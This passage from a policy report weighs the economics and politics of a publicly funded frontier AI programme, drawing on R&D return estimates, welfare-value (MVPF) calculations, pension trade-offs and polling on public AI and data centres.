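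*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) tested this with defence research, using data on 26 industries in rich countries over 23 years and on French companies from 1980 to 2015. Wars and elections change defence budgets for reasons that have little to do with, say, the prospects of the chemical industry. But these changes affect some industries much more than others, because aerospace always gets a larger share of the money than textiles. The economists used this difference to isolate the effect of public money.

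One study found that when public research spending in an industry rose by 10 per cent, private research spending rose by 5 to 6 per cent, an effect known as crowding in. In American aerospace, $3 billion of public spending on defence research in 2002 led to about $1.9 billion of private research spending, or 64 cents per public dollar. Campbell and colleagues use a lower figure of 25 cents per public dollar for nondefence research.

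US defence research grew by a third after the attacks of September 2001, but this raised annual productivity growth by only 0.005 percentage points. Moretti and colleagues also caution that they did not compare defence research with other ways to encourage innovation. Most usefully for a middle power, they found that public research in one country raises private research in the same industry abroad, so German companies already benefit from American research that Germany does not fund.

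Crowding out depends on how easily a country can find more researchers. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that this is hard to do quickly, so much of any increase in public research spending raises existing scientists' pay. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves might be 30 to 50 per cent too high. Pay rose most for specialists in defence work, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. According to Postrel's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, mining and civil engineers, who did little defence work, saw no such increase.

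Suppose a government budgets $1 billion a year to hire 2,000 AI researchers at $500,000 each. If its hiring pushes pay up to $650,000, it can hire only about 1,540, and every start-up and university in the country has to pay more too. There are far fewer people who can train a frontier model than there were physicists, so the effect could be severe. It would be milder if the programme persuaded researchers to return from California, because no domestic employer would lose them.

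Goolsbee's correction does not apply directly to Fieldhouse and Mertens, because they measured how much productivity rose for each dollar spent. If some of that money went into higher pay, their result already reflects it.

### Roads and railways

Infrastructure has lower returns than research, but the estimates are more consistent. Valerie Ramey's 2021 survey, cited by Fieldhouse and Mertens, suggests that 1 per cent more public infrastructure raises output by 0.065 to 0.12 per cent. The effect is about the same for research, but a country has far more infrastructure, so adding 1 per cent to it costs much more.

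The CBO estimates that infrastructure returns 12.4 per cent a year before wear and tear and 9.2 per cent after it. Roads and bridges therefore lose only about 3 per cent of their value each year. The formula used earlier for research then gives:

$0.124 ÷ (0.07 + 0.032) ≈ $1.22 of extra GDP per dollar

Returns vary widely around these averages. America's interstate highways may have given a boost that later roads could not repeat, because they connected the country for the first time. Public money can also partly replace what others would have spent. Campbell and colleagues note that when the federal government spends another dollar on infrastructure, state and local governments spend 15 cents less.

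Each year that the government spent the lower budget on average infrastructure would add about $1.1 billion a year to American output, after depreciation. The gain is modest but fairly safe, because projects such as bridges are still useful if they open late.

### The marginal value of public funds

GDP is a poor measure of what a pension or a hospital bed is worth. Nathaniel Hendren and Ben Sprung-Keyser used a different one, the marginal value of public funds (MVPF), to compare 133 American policies:

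MVPF = what the benefit is worth to recipients ÷ net cost to the government

The net cost is the original spending minus any money the government later gets back, for instance because recipients earn more and pay more tax. If a government gives someone $1 in cash and nothing else changes, the recipient gains $1 at a net cost of $1, so the marginal value of public funds (MVPF) is 1.

The Perry Preschool, a small experiment for poor children in Michigan in the 1960s, shows why the net cost matters. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2020), in *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies*, estimated that the government got back 92 per cent of its spending as the children grew up. For every $1,000 spent, the calculation is roughly:

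- The net cost is $1,000 − $920 = $80.
- The benefit to the families is about $3,500.
- The MVPF is $3,500 ÷ $80 ≈ 44.

A cash benefit for adults, by contrast, can cost the government more than it pays out. If someone who receives $1,000 works less and so pays $200 less in tax, the net cost is $1,200 and the MVPF is 0.83.

| Policy | Typical MVPF |
|---|---|
| Health and education for poor children | above 5 on average, often infinite |
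| Health insurance for adults | 0.40 to 1.63 |
| Housing vouchers and food stamps | 0.65 to 1.04 |
| Cash welfare and tax credits for poor households | below 0 to 1.20 |

An infinite MVPF means the policy eventually cost the government nothing. Four expansions of health insurance for children returned an average of $1.78 for every $1 spent. Not every children's programme did this well, and job training for young people had much lower returns. Many individual estimates are imprecise, so Hendren and Sprung-Keyser put more weight on the overall pattern.

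They gave no estimate for old-age pensions. The MVPF of a pension is probably close to 1, because a retired person values $1 of pension at about $1 and will not earn more as a result. It would be somewhat higher if people value the security of an income for life, and lower if the prospect of a pension leads them to retire early.

By a similar calculation, a British AI programme with the lower budget of £8.9 billion a year would have to raise national income by £17.7 billion a year to reach an MVPF of 5. This assumes the Treasury collects 38 per cent of the extra income in tax. It would then get back £6.7 billion, leaving a net cost of £2.2 billion, and people would keep the other £11 billion, which is five times the net cost.

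| MVPF | Extra national income needed, lower budget | Extra national income needed, upper budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1, like a simple cash payment | £8.9 billion (0.28% of GDP) | £93 billion (2.9%) |
| 5, like a good children's programme | £17.7 billion (0.56%) | £184 billion (5.8%) |
| Infinite, so it pays for itself | £23.4 billion (0.74%) | £244 billion (7.7%) |

The table counts only income that Britain would not get by renting American models or running a cheaper one of its own. The targets are demanding but conceivable on the lower budget. On the upper budget, a British programme would have to make national income almost 6 per cent higher than the alternatives would, which is very hard to believe in normal times.

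### Whether the averages apply to AI

Estimates that research returns several dollars for each dollar spent are averages from research quite different from training a frontier model. They may not apply to a public AI programme, even though supporters could cite them to argue that it would be a bargain.

About 54 per cent of US spending on nondefence research pays people. Some are students who later take their skills to companies, and Campbell and colleagues count their training as one source of the return. The lower budget could support 60,000 researchers at $200,000 each, including equipment. Leicht's plan would spend ten times as much each year but employ about 3,160 people. It would spend much of its money on imported chips, which would raise incomes mainly in Taiwan and the United States.

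Public research also includes a larger share of basic research, which seeks new knowledge without a product in mind. Fieldhouse and Mertens calculate that 34 cents of each federal nondefence research dollar goes on basic research. Companies spend 6 cents of each research dollar on it. This may explain why public research returns 171 per cent a year to society and private research only about 56 per cent. A frontier programme would do much the same work as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the private figure is probably the better guide to its return.

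Frontier models also go out of date faster than most research. Putting faster rates of decay into the same formula changes the result dramatically:

| Value lost each year | Extra GDP per dollar at a 171% return | Extra GDP per dollar at a 56% return |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | $7.43 | $2.43 |
| 50% | $3.00 | $0.98 |
| 100% | $1.60 | $0.52 |

If a programme earns the private return and its results lose half their value every year, it roughly breaks even. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the return or the rate of loss for a public AI developer. The skills of the programme's staff would last longer than its models, and AI might be more useful than the average invention.

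Even the 56 per cent may be too high for a late entrant. Society benefits from research mostly through ideas that other people can use, and a developer that spends two years learning what American companies already know adds few new ones. Catching up can still be worthwhile because it gives the country people who understand the existing ideas. Campbell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jaramillo and Kim, who found that extra research investment in South Korea raised patents and exports in the chosen fields, with the largest effects after about 15 years. But South Korean companies could spend many years selling what they had learned to make, while a middle power's AI developer might never catch up with the products it was copying.

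Some benefits of a public programme, such as bargaining power, do not appear in any of these averages. If the companies and governments of a coalition spent $100 billion a year on American models, and a credible domestic rival made the sellers cut their prices by 10 per cent, the coalition would save $10 billion a year. That would nearly pay for the lower budget, though a follower might achieve most of the same discount.

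A publicly owned frontier model could also provide secure access to AI as a backup. Economists who measure productivity would record no benefit from the backup in years when nobody needed it, just as they found little benefit from much defence research. A government would have to judge its value separately.

The strongest economic case is for AI research that companies neglect, such as work on safety, new training methods and languages with few speakers. It resembles the public research that Fieldhouse and Mertens studied, because others can build on the results and much of the money goes to training people. It also costs far less than a frontier model. A government that wanted the high returns would do better to fund this research first, and not to cut existing science to pay for a frontier programme. Campbell and colleagues estimate that a $12 billion cut to ordinary research would eventually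 cost about $47 billion in lost GDP.

### Who gains and who loses

None of these measures shows whose gain matters more. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser compare two policies by multiplying the MVPF of each by the value society places on an extra dollar for its recipients. Suppose a pension has an MVPF of 1 and an AI programme has one of 1.5. If voters think a dollar is worth twice as much to a poor pensioner as to the average person who benefits from AI, the pension scores 2 and the AI programme 1.5. The government should then not cut the pension to fund the AI programme, even though the AI programme is more efficient.

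Low returns are therefore no argument against helping people who cannot work. Payments to families with disabled children had some of the lower MVPFs among children's programmes, and few voters would abolish them for that reason. Ralph Abernathy made a similar point about poverty when he protested at the Apollo launch.

Pensioners also have a claim to public money regardless of what spending on them returns. They paid contributions for decades because the state promised them an income, and a 75-year-old cannot easily go back to work if the state breaks that promise. A government can change pensions fairly if it gives people long notice, but an AI programme that must start quickly would not leave time for this.

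The first people to gain from a frontier programme would be well-off. Leicht's plan would pay a senior researcher as much each year as 320 to 510 average British state pensions. Chip suppliers and landowners near the data centres would also gain. Ordinary taxpayers would gain later, if the programme raised productivity or prevented a damaging cut-off, and those who lost their jobs to AI might not gain at all.

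But protecting every pension does not always help the poor. Britain raises its state pension each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth or 2.5 per cent, and wealthy pensioners get the increase too. The OBR estimated that by 2029–30 this rule would cost £15.5 billion a year more than raising pensions in line with earnings. Younger workers pay for much of that, and many of them might prefer to spend £8.9 billion of it on something that could raise their wages. They might also prefer cheaper housing or childcare.

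A government could avoid the conflict with pensioners by taxing the companies and shareholders who profit most from AI. That would be fairer than cutting benefits, but the same revenue could pay for preschools instead.

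## Opinion polls and political positions

No pollster seems to have asked voters whether they would pay a stated sum for a publicly owned frontier developer. Existing polls cover related subjects, such as federal research money, shares in AI companies and data centres. Most are American, so they are weak evidence of opinion in the middle powers, where the question matters most.

### Support when nobody mentions the cost

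The closest poll question dates from September 2023, when the polling company SSRS interviewed 1,006 American adults for Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023). About half of them heard a proposal for a "publicly funded and publicly run technology hub" that would compete with the big AI companies. Of that group, 73 per cent supported it, with large majorities in both parties. But the wording favoured a yes, because people first heard that some policymakers feared the companies would "abuse their power", heard no opposing argument, and were not told what the hub would cost.

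Support is lower when the question is worded more neutrally. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey that asked 2,519 American adults whether they supported "federal funding for research that involves artificial intelligence". About 47 per cent agreed (only 7 per cent strongly), 32 per cent disagreed and the rest were neutral. Industry funding for the same research was slightly more popular, at 52 per cent. Support is higher for science in general, with nearly seven in ten Americans wanting Congress to spend more taxpayers' money on science and technology, according to Research!America's *National Survey Shows Americans Want Congress to Invest More in Science*, though that group campaigns for research funding.

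Americans are more willing to share AI's profits than to pay for AI. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 adults about making AI companies transfer 50 per cent of their stock to a publicly owned fund, as in the Sanders levy. Support was 69 per cent among the half who weren't told the idea came from Sanders and 64 per cent among the half who were. Chance alone could explain that gap, but among Republicans support fell from 59 to 48 per cent. In a July survey reported in Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 1,000 adults chose the AI policies they wanted from a list of seven. The most popular, at 40 per cent, was a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay everyone a dividend. Companies would pay under both proposals, whereas a middle power's own taxpayers would pay for most of its programme.

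Democrats are more likely than Republicans to want public ownership, but less likely to consider American leadership in AI important. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found in June that 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats thought American leadership extremely or very important (43 per cent of all 3,488 adults). Support for the Sanders levy was higher among Democrats, at 82 per cent. A public frontier programme could appeal to Democrats as public ownership and to Republicans as a way to lead in AI, but each group might dislike the part that appeals to the other.

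People in Britain say they want technological independence but doubt the government could deliver it. *UK Compass*, a study by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, asked 2,774 adults in December 2025 to choose between protection and economic opportunity on six issues. On digital sovereignty, broadly national control over technology and data, they chose protection by at least three to one. Yet 80 per cent distrusted the government's ability to control AI.

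British support for public ownership also depends heavily on the industry. In May 2026, 82 per cent wanted water companies in the public sector and 70 per cent wanted energy companies there, according to YouGov's *Most Britons think water and energy companies should be nationalised*. ISPreview's *YouGov Find Limited Support for Nationalisation of UK Broadband and Phone* (2026) reports that only 38 per cent wanted the same for internet and phone providers. AI is probably closer to broadband than to water, because customers can switch supplier.

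### What a price does to support

The best evidence on how price affects support comes from a poll that Public First conducted for Politico in January 2026. According to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37 per cent of Americans would support a new data centre in their area and 28 per cent would oppose it. The pollsters then asked about higher energy bills. The table compares the answers with two other cases in which people heard something that might reduce their support.

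| Proposal | Support at first | What pollsters added | Support then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local data centre | 37% | $5 a month on energy bills | 23% |
| Local data centre | 37% | $50 a month on energy bills | 12% |
| A team of government AI experts | 77% | "Government is already too big" | 62% |
| Half of AI companies' stock for the public | 69% | Sanders's name | 64% |

A $5 rise reduced support by more than a third. The question about experts also changed from support or oppose to a choice between two statements, so the objection may not explain the whole drop. The drop was much larger among Republicans, from 65 to 44 per cent, than among Democrats, from 86 to 82 per cent.

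For comparison, this is roughly what the two AI budgets would cost per household each month:

| Who pays | Lower budget | Upper budget |
|---|---|---|
| Leicht's coalition | $4 | $45 |
| United States | $8 | $78 |
| Germany | $24 | $250 |
| Britain | $35 | $360 |

In Leicht's coalition, the two budgets happen to cost nearly the same as the two price rises in the poll. But the poll's 23 and 12 per cent can't be read as European support for the lower and upper budgets, because it was about Americans' energy bills and a building near their homes, whereas taxes fall more heavily on the rich and governments can delay them by borrowing. The 73 per cent who liked a public hub are an even worse guide, because they were given no price, and Americans in the 1960s liked the space programme less once pollsters named its cost.

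Pollsters do not seem to have asked people to choose between spending on public AI and spending on hospitals or pensions. The closest evidence is a ranking of issues by importance in Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026). AI came 30th of 40 in March 2026, though it was rising faster than any other issue. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 per cent of Americans would keep safety and data rules even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent would put speed first, so a government trying to catch up quickly would have to justify the hurry.

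### Data centres near home

Any frontier programme needs somewhere to put its chips. Leicht's, spread over five sites, would need more than a gigawatt at each.

In most American polls, more people oppose a local data centre than support one, but the size of the gap depends on the answers offered. In early March 2026, 71 per cent told Gallup they would oppose an AI data centre in their area, and 27 per cent were in favour. Nuclear power stations faced far less opposition in the same survey (Washington Examiner, *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas*, 2026). At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center offered 1,330 people a neutral answer, which 30 per cent chose, while 49 per cent were opposed and 21 per cent in favour. A ministry looking for sites should therefore expect about half the public to oppose it and many others to be open to persuasion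 either way.

Support for data centres has fallen quickly. When Public First repeated its question in July, support for one within three miles had fallen to 24 per cent, from 37 per cent in January, according to BTW Media. That fall was about as large as the one produced by the $5 price. In separate polls by Embold Research, support fell from 43 per cent in August 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*.

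Democrats are more likely than Republicans to favour public ownership but also more likely to oppose data centres, which is awkward for supporters of public AI. In the July poll, 53 per cent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris opposed a nearby data centre, compared with 33 per cent of Trump voters (Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*).

Researchers disagree about why people oppose data centres. Embold's chief executive blames energy costs. But the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* describes a November 2025 Harvard survey of 1,000 Americans, who also weighed pollution, jobs and quality of life, as they would for a factory or warehouse. Polling by Milltown Partners, which advises AI companies, found that few opponents live near a data centre, and Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026)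 interprets the opposition as anger about AI in general.

The reason people object affects the budget. If they mainly object to higher bills, a government can compensate them. Leicht's $80 billion for political support would refund a $5 monthly rise to every household in his coalition, or a $50 rise to about one in seven. Refunds will achieve less if people object to AI itself. Nobody has tested whether they would mind a data centre less if the state owned it and it served their hospital.

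### Arguments over a state-built model

Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist, called in May 2026 for a frontier-level model under public control. According to New Savanna's summary of the column, *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026), he thinks people have debated AI's harms so much that they have neglected what they want from it, and that the benefits will not reach the public without deliberate investment. He points out that AI's success in predicting protein shapes depended on the Protein Data Bank, which has had public funding since the 1970s. He also wants the government to subsidise compute for universities and guarantee a market for AI that solves public problems. The protein example is a good argument for public data but a weaker one for a public frontier model, because a private company, Google DeepMind, built the best-known program that used the data.

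Klein's idea is known as a "public option", meaning a government service that competes with private ones without replacing them. The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders make a more specific case for it in Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026). They argue that a public model would set a minimum standard that companies had to beat to win customers, while the state would collect its part of the profits through taxes instead of owning shares. This works only if the public model is good enough to tempt customers away. Their example, Switzerland's Apertus, is too far behind the frontier to put much pressure on OpenAI.

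Jeremy Nighohossian of the Competitive Enterprise Institute gave the free-market reply a week after Klein's column, in the Washington Examiner article *The government has no business in AI* (2026). He argues that governments are good at running programmes with clear rules, such as pension payments, but bad at making commercial products. He adds that a public developer would have to bid against the richest companies for engineers and chips and satisfy political demands over sites, union labour and American equipment, and that its model would be obsolete before it was finished. The past projects and the growth of Anthropic's spending support much of this. Nighohossian wants governments to use private AI instead, but on 12 June, five days after his article appeared, the US government cut off foreign governments' access to the best private models.

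Conservatives also fear what a government could do with a model that answers everyone's questions. Its designers must decide which sources to trust, so, as Nighohossian notes, the party in power could favour the *Wall Street Journal* over the *New York Times* or the reverse. Readers can see a newspaper's bias by comparing it with another paper, but a bias in a model's training is harder to spot. Whichever party built the model would also hand it to its opponents after losing an election. Private owners make the same choices with less public scrutiny. In June, 52 per cent of voters called big technology companies a greater threat than big government, and 47 per cent said the opposite, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. A developer owned by many governments would be harder for any one of them to influence, which favours a coalition.

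Other conservatives worry more that public support would become permanent. In The Blaze (2026), Daniel Horowitz attacks OpenAI's offer of shares and expects a public stake to become an excuse for endless subsidies and bailouts. His argument applies even more strongly to a developer that the state owns outright.

European governments are already spending on AI, and some of the argument there is about who directs the money. Cominassi and Bani, in *Who Decides What Public Money Builds*, argue that a publicly funded model can still be closed to inspection and shaped by its suppliers. They praise Spain's ALIA project, which trained open models in Spanish, Catalan, Valencian, Basque and Galician on a public supercomputer. They want parties to put the choices about payment, control and purpose to voters in the French and Italian elections of 2027. A mandate won then could last until 2032, long enough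 to reach a first frontier model on Leicht's timetable, provided neither government fell early. Ministers would also find it harder to abandon a programme they had campaigned on.

The left is divided over whether governments should own AI. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and concludes that it cannot remain privately owned. In Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026), Peter Dorman prefers purpose trusts, which would own AI companies and bind each to a stated public aim, so that no single government decides what AI is for. Ro Khanna, the congressman for Silicon Valley, focuses on taxing billionaires and regulating AI in The Nation's *AI for the People*.

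Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, doubts that the public should fund AI at all. If the state pays for the infrastructure while companies keep their power, public money strengthens the industry it was meant to check. Europe's gigafactories, which are publicly subsidised but privately owned, are a fair example. A public programme would also commit society to this technology before anyone had asked whether people want it. About a quarter of the Americans surveyed by Eom and colleagues agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits, and half disagreed. The group that agreed is large enough to matter in a close vote on the budget.

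### How long support might last

A frontier programme would need money from several parliaments in a row, but a poll measures opinion in one week. Opinion on unfamiliar policies is especially unstable. In September 2019, researchers brought 523 American voters to Dallas for three days of discussion and polled them before and after. Hoffman writes in *The Irony of Health Care's Public Option* that their views on some topics changed "wildly". Many people know little about AI policy. Pew Research Center found that three times as many Americans thought China led in AI as thought the United States did, and a third were unsure.

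Campaigners will exploit public concern about data centres. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* tested two statements critical of how companies build them. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 44 points for the statement in favour of protecting consumers and making companies pay their share, but by only 4 points for the one in favour of slowing or stopping construction. In Britain, *UK Compass* found that hopeful messages with no concrete plan did well at first but lost their appeal once people had thought about them. The same might happen if ministers launched a programme with a speech about national greatness.

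Polls also count everyone equally, but people with a lot at stake tend to have more political influence. Suppose a data centre adds $50 a month to the bills of 100,000 nearby households. Together they lose $60 million a year, only half a per cent of the lower budget. But each household loses $600 a year and has a reason to attend meetings and vote on the issue, while supporters elsewhere gain a protection they may never notice. Local opposition has stopped billions of dollars' worth of American projects, according to the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor*. Private AI companies would have even more to lose from a public rival than these households, and more money to spend opposing it.

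Small groups can also sustain an unpopular programme, as they did for much of Apollo, and AI's low rank among voters' concerns would give party leaders some freedom to act. They would have less freedom in a coalition of countries. If the 29 countries that Leicht would start with each vote every four or five years, about six hold a national election in any given year, and in each election an opposition party could promise to stop paying.
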